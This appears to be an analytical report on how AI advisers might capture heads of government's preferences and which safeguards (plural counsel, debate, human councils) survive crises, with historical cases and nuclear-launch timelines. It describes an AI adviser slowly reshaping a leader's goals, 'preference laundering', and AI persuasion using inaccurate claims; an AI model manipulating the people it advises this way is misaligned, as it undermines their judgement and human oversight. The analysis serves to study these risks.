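# Which safeguards on AI advice to leaders survive crises and competition between states

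## The safeguards, and how a crisis can defeat them

Preference capture is the gradual reshaping of a leader's goals and values by the AI system that advises him. A leader who receives a wrong forecast keeps his goals and will usually learn of the mistake from events, but a captured leader sees events that serve his new goals as success. Three safeguards could prevent this or limit the damage: counsel from several sources, structured debate among advisers, and a council of people who must take part in the decision. All three take time, which is short in a crisis and may be even shorter if a rival state's leader follows one AI system and consults nobody else.

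### How an adviser can change what a leader wants

Suppose a prime minister takes office wanting to settle a border dispute and asks the same AI assistant about it every morning. The assistant always answers accurately and never recommends war, but its briefings focus on credibility, such as which concessions the neighbour would read as weakness and which troop movements earned respect. After some months he prefers firm steps as the best means to a settlement. After a year he describes himself in speeches as a man who does not yield. In the second year the neighbour offers terms he would have accepted on his first day in office, and he refuses them because he no longer wants a settlement.

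The prime minister is invented, but the stages of his drift follow a scheme in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which distinguishes four layers of preference: short-term wants, goals that serve as means to an end, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Kanwal and Tran argue that people form and revise all of these through interaction with tools, institutions and each other, whereas much AI research treats preferences as fixed, so that a system only has to discover them. Most of the studies they review concern everyday matters such as saving, health and medical treatment, so applying their argument to a head of government is an inference.

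The paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a more extreme version of this, in which a system's own objectives pass into the user's preferences over a long interaction. A system that knows a person's values and weak points can choose the arguments most likely to persuade them, and a leader's daily adviser would know both well. Consistent framing is enough to cause capture, as with the prime minister, even if the system has no objectives of its own.

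Heads of government already consult such systems. In December 2025, at an Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk, President Trump reportedly spent hours putting questions to Grok, Musk's chatbot (Cortellessa, 2026, *What Trump Has Built*, TIME magazine; passage reprinted in Goddard, 2026, *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*). Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok replied that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. U.S. forces seized Maduro the following month, and crowds celebrated. Officials told TIME that Trump was left thinking Grok was ingenious.

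Trump took a question about the use of force to one commercial system, Grok, and, on this account, thought more highly of it afterwards. This is not a case of capture, because he asked for a forecast and the forecast seems to have been right. None of this establishes that Grok influenced his decision, a caution that IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* repeats from Euronews.

President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea has been more open. He published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his side of a dispute over who should attend cabinet meetings. His office said that he had used it to verify legal facts and not to make government decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026). An opposition lawmaker accused him of wording the question to get a favourable reply, which would mean that the leader had influenced the AI. Before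 he took office, Lee had said that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

The best measurements of how strongly such a system can move the person who consults it come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The team, based largely at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 text conversations, in which AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and had three weeks to prepare, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as canvassers at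 getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to human message length and typing speed did.

The number of claims seems to explain much of the advantage. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed ones about 12, and the number of claims correlated closely with persuasive effect across all the groups. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

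These results carry two large caveats for a leader. The participants were online volunteers discussing British policy by text with strangers, and the AI systems had instructions to persuade. A prime minister may instead be listening to a minister he has trusted for twenty years, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience knows. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that ability alone will make a human adviser as persuasive as an AI.

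### What each safeguard can catch

Plural counsel is advice from several independent sources, human or AI, that reaches the leader without anyone merging it into one view first. It exposes the slant of a single source, because the leader sees that the others disagree. If a chief of staff or an AI system condenses five opinions into one page, the leader again has only one source. The safeguard also fails if the sources all draw on the same model, because they are then not independent. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reported that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the United Arab Emirates' cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* page lists the same system as an advisory member of all federal, ministerial and government company boards.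 If its advice is slanted, the slant could enter at every level at once, and a cabinet that compares the views of several boards might mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

Separate systems may give a leader different advice, with one system's advice carrying much more weight than the rest. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, report on a workshop in which experts worked through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan with an AI adviser available. They note that a system built by the Defense Department may recommend different actions from one built elsewhere in government, and that the agencies with the most money will probably own the best systems.

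In structured debate, advisers are assigned to argue against each other before a judge, here the leader or his council. This can expose an argument that looks strong only because nobody has attacked it. Three independent advisers may all accept the same bad assumption, but in a debate at least one person or AI system has the job of contesting it. The weak point is the judge. A captured leader will judge the arguments by his new goals. If the number of claims also sways him, as it swayed participants in the persuasion experiments, the side that makes more claims will have an advantage even when it is no more accurate. Those experiments tested one-to-one conversations, however, not debates.

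A human council is a group of people whom a leader must consult, or whose consent he must have, before a decision takes effect. It changes what he can do, whereas plural counsel and debate change only what he hears. Because its members have their own goals, it can stop a leader whose goals have already changed. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) makes the general case for such checks in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, her answer to a journalist who asked how anyone can tell whether a president with an AI assistant is still in control. She replies that the more powerful the decision-maker, the more he needs to be part of a network that holds his power to account, and that "there's no simple way to surveil for good use."

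Much depends on whether the council can veto a decision or only has a right to be heard. Without a veto, it can warn a captured leader, but the warning will not persuade them. Even a veto gives little protection if the council's members owe their posts to the leader, or if they all prepared for the meeting with the same AI system.

### Crisis and the decision window

In *The Crisis Approach*, Boin and ‘t Hart use a 1989 definition of crisis by Rosenthal, Charles and ‘t Hart. It has three components: a serious threat to a system's basic structures or fundamental values, time pressure, and a high degree of uncertainty. Climate change is a serious threat, but most policymakers do not feel it as urgent, so by this definition it does not produce a crisis.

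Uncertainty makes a fluent adviser with a definite answer attractive, but it also makes a second opinion more valuable. Boin and ‘t Hart retell the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators misread a warning signal and kept applying the right remedy for a problem the plant did not have. Each attempt made matters worse, until somebody worked out the real problem. A leader with only one adviser may have nobody to catch such a mistake.

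Time pressure is easier to put in figures. The decision window is the time left for deliberation once detection, communication and execution have been subtracted from the time before it is too late to act:

W = T − (D + C + E)

T is the time from the first sign of the event to the last moment when action still helps. D is the time needed to detect the event and confirm what it is, C is the time needed to get the information to the leader and the leader's order back out, and E is the time needed to carry out the order. The figures below are invented for illustration.

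| Event | T | D | C | E | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unidentified aircraft heads for the capital | 22 minutes | 7 | 3 | 8 | 4 minutes |
| A ship suspected of carrying weapons parts nears a port | 20 hours | 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 hours |
| A rival blockades an island with limited supplies | 16 days | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 days |

In the aircraft case, the leader has 22 minutes in total but only 4 to think. If identification takes two minutes longer than planned, he loses half his time to think. In the blockade case, a two-day delay uses only a third of the window. Warning of a nuclear attack, like the aircraft case, leaves a short window. A safeguard fits only if it takes no longer than W. Several AI systems can write their advice at the same time, but the leader has to read it one piece after another. Debaters have to wait for each other's arguments, and a council has to assemble, even if only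 by telephone.

AI systems that sift intelligence quickly could widen the window by shortening D, but the hours spent on confirmation are themselves a check. A government that cuts them to gain time for deliberation may end up deliberating about false information. In a letter to Trump, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cite a CNN report of a near miss. The U.S. military was preparing to intercept a Chinese vessel, based on an intelligence report about nuclear components, when officials discovered that the intelligence report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo.

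An AI adviser can also use up the time available for a decision. When the experts in the Taiwan workshop were offered a system that proposed military options, they immediately wanted to know how it had reached them and how closely its advice matched that of the people around the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that AI could slow a decision as well as speed it up.

Finally, T is an estimate. Boin and 't Hart stress that a crisis is the product of shared perception, and that urgency depends partly on how people describe the threat. A leader who gets his estimate of the deadline from his AI adviser lets that adviser influence whether there is time to consult anyone else. Relying on the adviser's claims about a rival has the same effect. If the rival gains a speed advantage, meaning whatever a state gains by deciding before its rival does, T is shorter. If the rival only appears to gain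 one, the leader may give up his safeguards unnecessarily.

### Four forms of bypass

A bypass is the defeat of a safeguard, and it takes one of four forms.

- The leader skips the safeguard, as the House Democrats allege Trump did when he consulted Grok "but not Congress" before the attack on Venezuela.
- He narrows it to fewer people, for instance when he usually hears twelve ministers and now calls in the three who can reach his office within the hour.
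- It becomes a formality, as when a council meets and votes but nobody at the table feels able to contradict the machine.
- He removes it beforehand by delegation, as when he authorises an automated system to fire on any aircraft that crosses a certain line.

The Venezuelan example is uncertain because it comes from a letter by House Judiciary Committee Democrats, who are political opponents of the president and relied on press reports. The letter's chronology also puts a few weeks between the conversation with Grok and the attack. If the allegation is right, lack of time does not obviously explain the omission, and leaders also skip safeguards outside crises.

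When a safeguard has become a formality, its failure is the hardest kind to detect from outside, because the minutes still show that the meeting took place. The Taiwan workshop suggests how this might happen. One expert compared having an AI at the national security table to having Henry Kissinger there, and Chivvis and Kavanagh expect that pressure to go along with such a system could sideline even experienced specialists, especially when time is short. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, which psychologists call automation bias. The workshop produced informed judgement rather than measurements, but the mechanism it describes requires only that a junior analyst not want to be wrong in front of the president.

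With delegation, the leader grants the authority in calm conditions, so nobody has to decide during the crisis to drop the safeguard. In one of the workshop's scenarios, China had built an AI system deep into its decision-making and removed the human, and had perhaps made this known to show that it would not back down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the idea to irrevocable commitments, such as a promise to retaliate against the use of weapons of mass destruction even if doing so also harms the retaliating state. It adds that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let a leader depend on a much smaller coalition of supporters. The officials and officers whose cooperation an order now requires act as an informal council in most governments, though nobody designed it, and this automation would weaken it.

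### Slow capture and short crises

Capture takes months or years, but a crisis may last only an afternoon. A leader who relies on one AI system that afternoon, and on his usual advisers before and after, risks one bad decision, but he will probably still want the same things the following week.

The persuasion experiments give this some support. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI systems' effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so a small effect remained after a single conversation. The follow-up was not preregistered, and it concerned opinions on policy, which are less deeply held than a statesman's goals. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, and slow capture depends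 on that.

However, a short bypass can start to change a leader's preferences. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people value an option more after choosing it, mostly where their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with, and that past investment makes them persist in failing courses of action. In a crisis, a leader often faces a question on which he has no settled view. If he orders a strike on Monday because a machine recommended it, by Friday he may be more attached to the war than the machine's arguments alone would have made him. It would take further reliance on the same adviser to turn that change into capture.

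A state can suspend a procedure for a few hours without its leader being captured by his AI software. But even a brief suspension matters a great deal in three cases.

One way a crisis can defeat the safeguards is that the leader enters it already captured. Two years on, the prime minister in the border dispute sees every incident at the frontier as a test of his firmness. Extra counsel, or a debate that he judges himself, helps him little because he weighs the arguments by his altered goals. A council that can withhold consent is the only safeguard that does not depend on persuading him, and if he bypasses it during the crisis, nothing else prevents him from acting on those goals.

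Another is a single irreversible act taken on captured advice, meaning advice distorted to serve the ends of the system or of whoever controls it. The leader's own goals may be intact. Suppose he wants to protect his capital, his adviser tells him that an aircraft is hostile, and he has four minutes to decide. What matters then is whether he can undo the step, not how long the bypass lasts. A government can lift a blockade or release a ship, but it cannot undo shooting down an aircraft. Delegated retaliation is the extreme case, because the leader gives up the chance to reconsider before he knows what the crisis will look like.

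Emergency practices also sometimes become permanent. The council that the leader suspended for a week does not resume, or resumes with less to decide, and the single AI adviser he used in the crisis now briefs him every morning. This is more likely after a success than after a failure, because a leader whose AI system got one hard call right has a respectable reason to ask it again and to ask others less. Slow capture, for which the crisis was too short, can then happen over months and years.

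## Human advisory groups in crises that last hours or days

Governments sought advice from several advisers long before they could consult AI systems, so the record of human advisers gives some idea of how well this safeguard would work in a crisis now. Most of the well-studied cases are American. Few ended within a day, so we can learn more from them about crises that last days than about those that last hours.

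### What multiple advocacy requires

The political scientist Alexander George worked out a detailed version of plural counsel, which he called multiple advocacy. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, starts from the fact that government departments disagree about policy anyway. An executive can suppress these disagreements or turn them into a balanced debate. To get a balanced debate, he has to make sure that every interesting option has an advocate, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct faults in the process before they affect his choice.

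Unequal resources among advisers can decide a debate in advance. George explains in the notes to the article that an adviser's influence depends partly on his access to the president, whether his department will carry out the policy, and the allies he can find in Congress or the press. AI systems could widen these gaps if the richest agencies own the best ones, as Chivvis and Kavanagh expect.

George wants the president's national security adviser to run the system day to day, as its custodian. He thinks the custodian should not also recommend policies, defend them in public or carry them out, because these roles could bias him. In 1965, for example, President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reportedly favoured sending troops to the Dominican Republic. George remarks that this must have made it hard for Bundy to protect the president's other options. An AI system that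 summarises the advisers' views and also makes its own recommendation would have the same conflict of roles.

Multiple advocacy works only if the advocates have roughly equal weight, the president takes part in managing the process, and there is enough time for debate. George concedes in a note that short, stressful crises are likely to strain the system just when a balanced look at the options matters most. In 1959, Roger Hilsman, another political scientist, had qualified his own account of policy-making with the proviso "that the circumstances make no demand for speed."

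George also identified nine malfunctions in American decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation. Some produce agreement that means little: the president and his advisers agree too quickly on what the problem is, the advisers settle their differences in private and present a unanimous recommendation, or the president never asks how firm their consensus is. In others, he doesn't hear a view because the debate leaves out some options, an unpopular option has no advocate, or nobody is willing to tell him that he has to face a hard decision. In the rest, information or advice isn't checked: the president depends on a single channel of information, only a plan's supporters have examined its assumptions, or one adviser objects and nobody qualified follows the objection up. Relying on a single adviser means depending on a single channel by definition, and it makes most of the other malfunctions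 more likely.

Even a vigorous debate can be badly informed. In 1954 President Eisenhower's advisers argued over whether to send American aircraft to relieve the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, and Eisenhower decided against it. George considers the debate unusually effective but adds that none of the participants had adequate analysis to support their arguments. General Matthew Ridgway, who opposed intervention, was preparing a detailed study to back his position but seems to have submitted it after the president had decided. AI systems might have supplied such analysis in time, if each side had had access to one.

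### What stress does to advice

Moderate stress often improves decisions, because people become more alert and look harder for information. Beyond some point, more stress makes decisions worse, so performance plotted against stress forms an upside-down U. *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (George, 1986) reviews the evidence and warns against relying too much on this curve. The turning point varies by person and task, and most of the experiments tested students on tasks much simpler than a president's.

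Past the turning point, people overlook important features of the situation and think more rigidly. They fall back on solutions that worked before, and they stop looking for information too soon because they find ambiguity hard to bear. George describes a habit called bolstering, in which a leader makes a hard choice easier by talking up one option to himself and running down the others. He may then decide sooner than he has to, to end the strain. Subordinates who flatter him, or who are under the same strain, make this more likely. An AI adviser that tends to agree with its user could have the same effect, and it would be available even when subordinates were not.

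Leaders also need time to get over their first reaction. When President Truman heard that China had entered the Korean War, he first blamed his Republican opponents and only then settled down to deal with the crisis. George points out that a sudden crisis may not leave time for this.

Ole Holsti's study of the summer of 1914, which George quotes, found many of these effects among European leaders. As stress increased, they exchanged far more messages but often ignored or rejected information that did not fit their expectations. They thought more about the immediate future and less about what would follow. They also came to believe that they and their allies had few options left while their adversaries were still relatively free to choose, so they felt less responsible for the consequences of their actions. A leader who sees only one course open to him and thinks that only the other side can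 prevent a war has little use for a range of advice, because all he needs from his advisers is how to carry out that course.

Levy and Mulligan (2021) argue that the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which set off the crisis, also removed the most powerful and effective proponent of peace in Vienna. They think that a similar crisis with him present would probably have ended differently. Nobody can test this claim, and scholars remain deeply divided over the origins of the war. But his death plausibly left an unpopular option without an advocate, which is one of the malfunctions on George's list and was not caused by the shortage of time.

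In a small group, stress increases the pressure to conform. Members push the colleague who keeps asking awkward questions to go along with the rest. George also describes a less obvious process, in which members come to rely on the group for comfort, as soldiers do on their combat unit, and stop challenging each other because they need each other's support. Several people who worked for President Johnson noticed this in his inner circle on Vietnam.

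The psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for what happens when members of a close-knit group under stress seek agreement to protect their self-esteem, instead of checking whether a policy will work or is morally acceptable. In his theory, they come to feel invulnerable and believe they are unanimous even when some of them have private doubts. Janis developed the theory largely from case studies of well-known fiascos, so it is better at describing how a group can go wrong than at predicting which groups will.

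Some presidents avoided relying on the same person for both comfort and advice. Calvin Coolidge kept his friend Frank Stearns near him for company but did not consult him on policy. A leader who confides in the AI system that also drafts his options has given up this precaution.

Large organisations sometimes work better in a crisis than in normal times, because officials search more widely for information and standard procedures and departmental manoeuvring get in the way less. According to George, these gains may disappear if there is very little time to decide. Departments then tend to apply an existing contingency plan unchanged to a situation it does not quite fit. Secrecy makes this more likely, because fewer outsiders examine the plan before the president approves it.

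### Whether crises shrink the circle of advisers

Governments under threat often leave important decisions to a few senior people and their closest advisers. If this always happened, as crisis researchers have long held, plural counsel would be at risk in every crisis. *Crisis Decision Making*, a 1993 article by the political scientists Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin, reassesses that view and describes several other patterns (in *Crisis Management*, Boin, 2008).

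After the explosion aboard Apollo 13, for example, managers on the ground gradually gave up control to the astronauts, who knew more about the damage. During the 1985 disaster at the Heizel football stadium in Brussels, where 39 people died, the Belgian interior minister deliberately left decisions to the authorities at the scene. The police at the stadium were paralysed. Junior officers watched the violence build up for about 25 minutes, but they had only vague instructions, could not reach their commander, and were not allowed to go over his head.

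't Hart and colleagues used such cases to derive hypotheses about which pattern to expect. The main variables are how much time pressure people feel and how the organisation worked before the crisis. A "mechanistic" organisation relies on routine and a formal chain of command, while a "pragmatic" one is used to working in flexible project teams.

| Time pressure | Organisation before the crisis | At the top | In the field |
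|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mechanistic | Attempts to centralise further | Paralysis |
| High | Pragmatic | Informal decentralisation, or leaving the problem to others | People on the spot act on their own judgement |
| Low | Mechanistic | Centralisation, with bargaining between agencies | Officials carry out existing plans, with bargaining between agencies |
| Low | Pragmatic | Formal decentralisation, with bargaining between agencies | Agencies act in different ways, with bargaining between them |

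These are proposals for further research, not findings. One of them matters for plural counsel because it places bargaining between agencies only in the rows with low time pressure. 't Hart and colleagues expect agencies to put their differences aside when they think they have only minutes or hours, and to take them up again when the urgency fades. Multiple advocacy depends on those differences. If 't Hart and colleagues are right, a leader in a crisis of a few hours could keep all his advisers in the room and still hear much less disagreement than a week earlier.

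Decentralisation also offers less reassurance about decisions on war, which are among those most likely to end up with a few people. 't Hart and colleagues take most of their counterexamples to the centralisation thesis from disasters, riots and accidents, and they grant that the thesis is more credible for American presidents in international crises and for the European monarchs of 1914.

Leaders also narrow their circle of advisers for reasons other than crises. *Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) cites William Newmann's argument that most presidents begin with a fairly formal process and eventually narrow their sources to a few trusted advisers. Pfiffner also compares Eisenhower's decision about Vietnam in 1954 with Johnson's decision to escalate the war in 1965. Eisenhower wanted officials with different views to debate in front of him. Johnson discouraged debate, and the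 head of the CIA noted that he "wanted no more divisions of opinion, no more bickering." Johnson had months to consult whomever he liked, so his narrow circle reflected his own preferences more than a deadline.

Comparing the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003, Elizabeth Saunders argues in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) that seasoned advisers cannot make up for an inexperienced president. Many of the same officials served under both George H. W. Bush and his son. The father could monitor them and draw on varied advice, whereas the son's inexperience made their biases worse. Experience also affects how strongly a leader prefers policies that appear certain. An AI system that gives one definite answer may therefore appeal most to inexperienced leaders, who are the least able to check it.

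According to threat rigidity theory, control narrows in a crisis and the people with power dominate. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* reports an experiment that tested this on 40 teams under pressure, each made up of a leader, an expert and a member without power. The teams were more likely to name the expert as most influential when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was incompetent. They tended to reach the correct choice in either case. So influence did not simply follow rank, and the teams apparently recognised competence. Recognising it may be harder with an AI expert, since participants in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The teams' problem also had a correct answer, while the problems leaders face in a crisis usually do not.

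Decision-making has often held up in real crises too. George cites a project led by Michael Brecher, whose first volumes covered Israel in 1967 and 1973, the United States during the Berlin blockade and three crises in the Middle East, and the Soviet leadership during the Prague Spring of 1968. In important respects, the quality of decisions improved or stayed acceptable. George cautions that the researchers could not measure stress directly, so they may have studied moderate stress, which the curve predicts will help. Another study judged the quality of Israel's 1967 decisions to be mixed. Several of these crises also lasted weeks or months, so they are weak evidence about how advice holds up in a crisis that lasts an afternoon.

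### The Cuban missile crisis

The best-known crisis in which a leader kept hearing competing advice is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On 16 October, President Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. He gathered a group of advisers, later known as the Executive Committee or ExComm, and they argued in secret for most of a week. On 22 October he announced on television a naval blockade of Cuba. It took effect two days later, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

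On the first day Kennedy and many of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. Over the following days the group took the blockade more seriously, while smaller teams wrote out the rival plans and criticised each other's work. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote in his memoir that the group would have taken a very different and much riskier course if its deliberations had become public or if it had had to decide within 24 hours. He was not a neutral witness, but the group's shift away from an air strike supports his claim.

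Time alone did not ensure a good decision. Eighteen months before the missile crisis, Kennedy approved the landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs after months of planning, and it failed within days. George reports in his 1972 notes that two of his students compared the two decisions using the psychologist N. R. F. Maier's rules for leading a problem-solving group, such as protecting minority opinions and asking for a second solution after the group has found its first. They found that Kennedy broke most of the rules in the Bay of Pigs decision and followed them in the missile crisis. George adds that leaders who know a crisis may disrupt their thinking can introduce special procedures to guard against this, and he gives the missile crisis as an example.

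Secrecy lengthened the decision window (T) and gave the ExComm much of its time to deliberate. The Soviet government had no reason to react as long as it did not know that the missiles had been discovered, and neither Congress nor the public was demanding an answer. But secrecy also meant that congressional leaders and most allies heard about the missiles only shortly before the broadcast, after Kennedy had made his decision. He could hear a range of views within the ExComm because he excluded nearly everybody else. A leader today might not get a week of secrecy, because commercial satellites and social media could expose the crisis sooner.

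The blockade also created time, but in a different way. An air strike would have settled most questions at once because it could not be undone. The blockade was a smaller step that left larger ones for later, so the ExComm could make several smaller decisions, with time to deliberate before each, instead of one large one. It also allowed Khrushchev to stop his ships without a fight. When a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba on 27 October, Kennedy could hold back from retaliating and wait another day. Careful debate in a capital does not slow down everyone in the field. 't Hart and colleagues attribute the shooting to improvisation by local commanders.

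The deadline was partly a matter of judgement. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, argued early on that it made little difference whether a Soviet missile came from Cuba or from Moscow. 't Hart and colleagues note that if his view had won, the United States might have deliberately chosen to do nothing. But the group soon agreed about the threat and how little time it had, and after that it mostly argued about what to do rather than whether it had to act at all.

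The crisis also put the advisers under severe strain. Theodore Sorensen, one of Kennedy's closest aides, wrote that fatigue could "numb the good sense as well as the senses of normally articulate men." In 1984 a former official told George that two important members of the group had been unable to cope and had become quite passive. Their colleagues noticed and took over their duties. Having several advisers therefore gives a leader backup as well as differing views. A leader with one AI adviser has no replacement if it fails, and the failure may be much harder to notice than a colleague's silence.

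Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who took part in the ExComm at Kennedy's request, disliked its loose discussions. He preferred the orderly arguments before the president that he remembered from Truman's time. George observes that Acheson had more influence under the earlier system.

### The Mayaguez seizure

In May 1975, Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, with about 40 crew. President Gerald Ford's government dealt with the crisis in less than three days. Ford consulted his advisers in four meetings of the National Security Council, but the discussion centred on how to use force and how soon. They remembered the *Pueblo*, a navy ship whose crew North Korea had held for eleven months in 1968, and feared that the Cambodians would move the *Mayaguez* crew to the mainland too.

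Marines landed on Koh Tang island, where planners believed the crew to be. The Cambodians had already moved the men elsewhere, and released them at about the time of the assault. Forty-one American servicemen died, 23 of them in a helicopter crash in Thailand during the preparations. The marines met many more defenders than they expected. A more accurate intelligence estimate existed but had not reached them.

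Ford later recalled that one of the most useful questions came from David Kennerly, the White House photographer, who asked whether a local commander might have seized the ship on his own initiative. If so, massive air strikes on Cambodia would punish the wrong people. Ford chose more limited strikes. Nobody had appointed Kennerly to disagree, and he had no department to defend. George's notes on the missile crisis describe the value of a person whose ignorance of a subject lets him ask questions the experts would not think of.

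Secrecy explains part of the contrast with Cuba. The White House announced the seizure within hours and called it piracy, so the public was already waiting for a response. Ford also had no slow option as convenient as a blockade, because the United States had no diplomatic relations with Cambodia's new rulers and was trying to reach them through China. But the stakes were far lower than in 1962, and a president who risks nuclear war has more reason to listen to doubters, so time alone cannot explain the difference. The crew came home alive and many Americans regarded the operation as a success, which made officials less likely to ask whether another day of argument could have saved the marines.

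### Appointed dissenters

If people are afraid to disagree in a crisis, a leader can order one of them to do it. Janis suggested that a group at risk of groupthink appoint a devil's advocate, who systematically criticises the consensus and puts forward alternatives. This small form of structured debate seems well suited to a short crisis, because it needs only one extra person and perhaps half an hour.

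Experiments give some support to devil's advocacy. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues had groups of business students work on a management case. The groups that used devil's advocacy made better recommendations than those that aimed for consensus, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than an assigned devil's advocate. One likely reason is that people treat an assigned objection as a performance and feel less need to reconsider.

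Severe disagreement can also keep a group from reaching any decision, as Joseph Bower found in an experiment that George discusses. Bower set up 58 budget committees of three business students each and varied whether the members shared the same goals. The committees had no leader and decided by majority or by unanimity. George suggests that a leader who makes the decision himself after hearing the debate could keep the benefit of conflict without the deadlock. Most heads of government work this way, but Bower did not test it, and its success depends on the leader's judgement.

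People inside government complain that appointed dissenters become tame. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy under Kennedy and Johnson, called this the "domestication" of dissenters. His main example was George Ball, the under secretary of state, who argued against escalation in Vietnam. Ball's colleagues came to treat him as the resident devil's advocate. They let him speak, felt they had given the other side a fair hearing, and carried on as before. The safeguard had been bypassed by becoming a formality, and it also made the group more confident that it had considered everything. Johnson's press secretary, George Reedy, also thought that devil's advocates achieved little.

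In February 1965 Vice President Hubert Humphrey made a last attempt to prevent the bombing of North Vietnam. According to a former official whom George quotes, the White House received his views coldly and kept him out of its inner councils for some months, until he decided to "get back on the team." Ball, by contrast, could go on dissenting because his dissent changed little. An official who watched both men would have had good reason to keep his doubts to himself.

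An AI system has no career to lose, so it could take on the role without Humphrey's fears. Its objections might still be discounted, as Ball's were, because everybody would know that it was objecting on instructions. In a debate between AI systems, this would apply to every speaker. George was still doubtful about devil's advocates in 1986, though he noted that real governments treat dissenters in more varied ways than laboratory studies of conformity suggest. His 1972 remedy requires more than appointing a dissenter. The dissenter needs staff and information comparable to those of his opponents, and when he objects, the president has to ask a qualified group to look into the objection. A government can probably do both in a crisis that lasts a week, but in one that lasts an afternoon it can do so only if the dissenter already has his staff and the group already exists.

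## Human councils when a decision must be made in minutes

A president warned of a nuclear attack would have only minutes to decide how to respond. A missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in about half an hour, and identifying the attack and passing on orders takes most of that time. The American procedure is the best-documented example of a council that has to work in minutes, because the United States has released far more about its nuclear decision-making than any other nuclear state.

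### From launch to impact

Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer who later campaigned for the abolition of nuclear weapons, gives a timeline for a Russian attack in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket |
| 4 | Early-warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear threat |
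| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call his advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president and recommends a response |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates and may consult other advisers |
| 17 to 20 | He gives his order and proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon war room sends the order to the crews |
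| 20 to 22 | The crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | The land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

These figures fit the formula for the decision window if we count from the launch. T is 27 minutes, because the missiles have to leave their silos before the warheads arrive. D is 4 minutes, for detection and the first assessment. C is 9 minutes, 6 to notify and brief the president and 3 to get his order to the crews. E is the 7 minutes the crews need to check the order and fire.

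W = 27 − (4 + 9 + 7) = 7 minutes

The radar check takes place during these seven minutes. If the radars confirm the attack only in the fifteenth minute, the president has two minutes left after learning that two kinds of sensor agree.

*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reports that a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes. The steps other than deliberation take 20 minutes in total, so at that pace the president would have no time to deliberate.

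Published estimates of the president's share differ partly because they count different things. Blair's 2018 article gives "six minutes or less" for some high-threat situations, in which the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds. President Reagan also wrote of six minutes in his memoirs. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, cites a Congressional Research Service figure of less than ten minutes. That period starts when somebody notifies the president, so it includes the briefing, and ends when the United States risks losing its ability to respond at all.

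All these estimates assume that the president wants to launch on warning, before the warheads land. He could also wait. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, Institute for Defense Analyses, 2019), a study requested by Congress, points out that a president can take as long as he needs. Submarines on patrol would survive the attack and could still retaliate. By waiting, he may lose the missiles in their silos, and perhaps his own life or his link to the forces, but if he survives he can deliberate for days.

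### A conference without a veto

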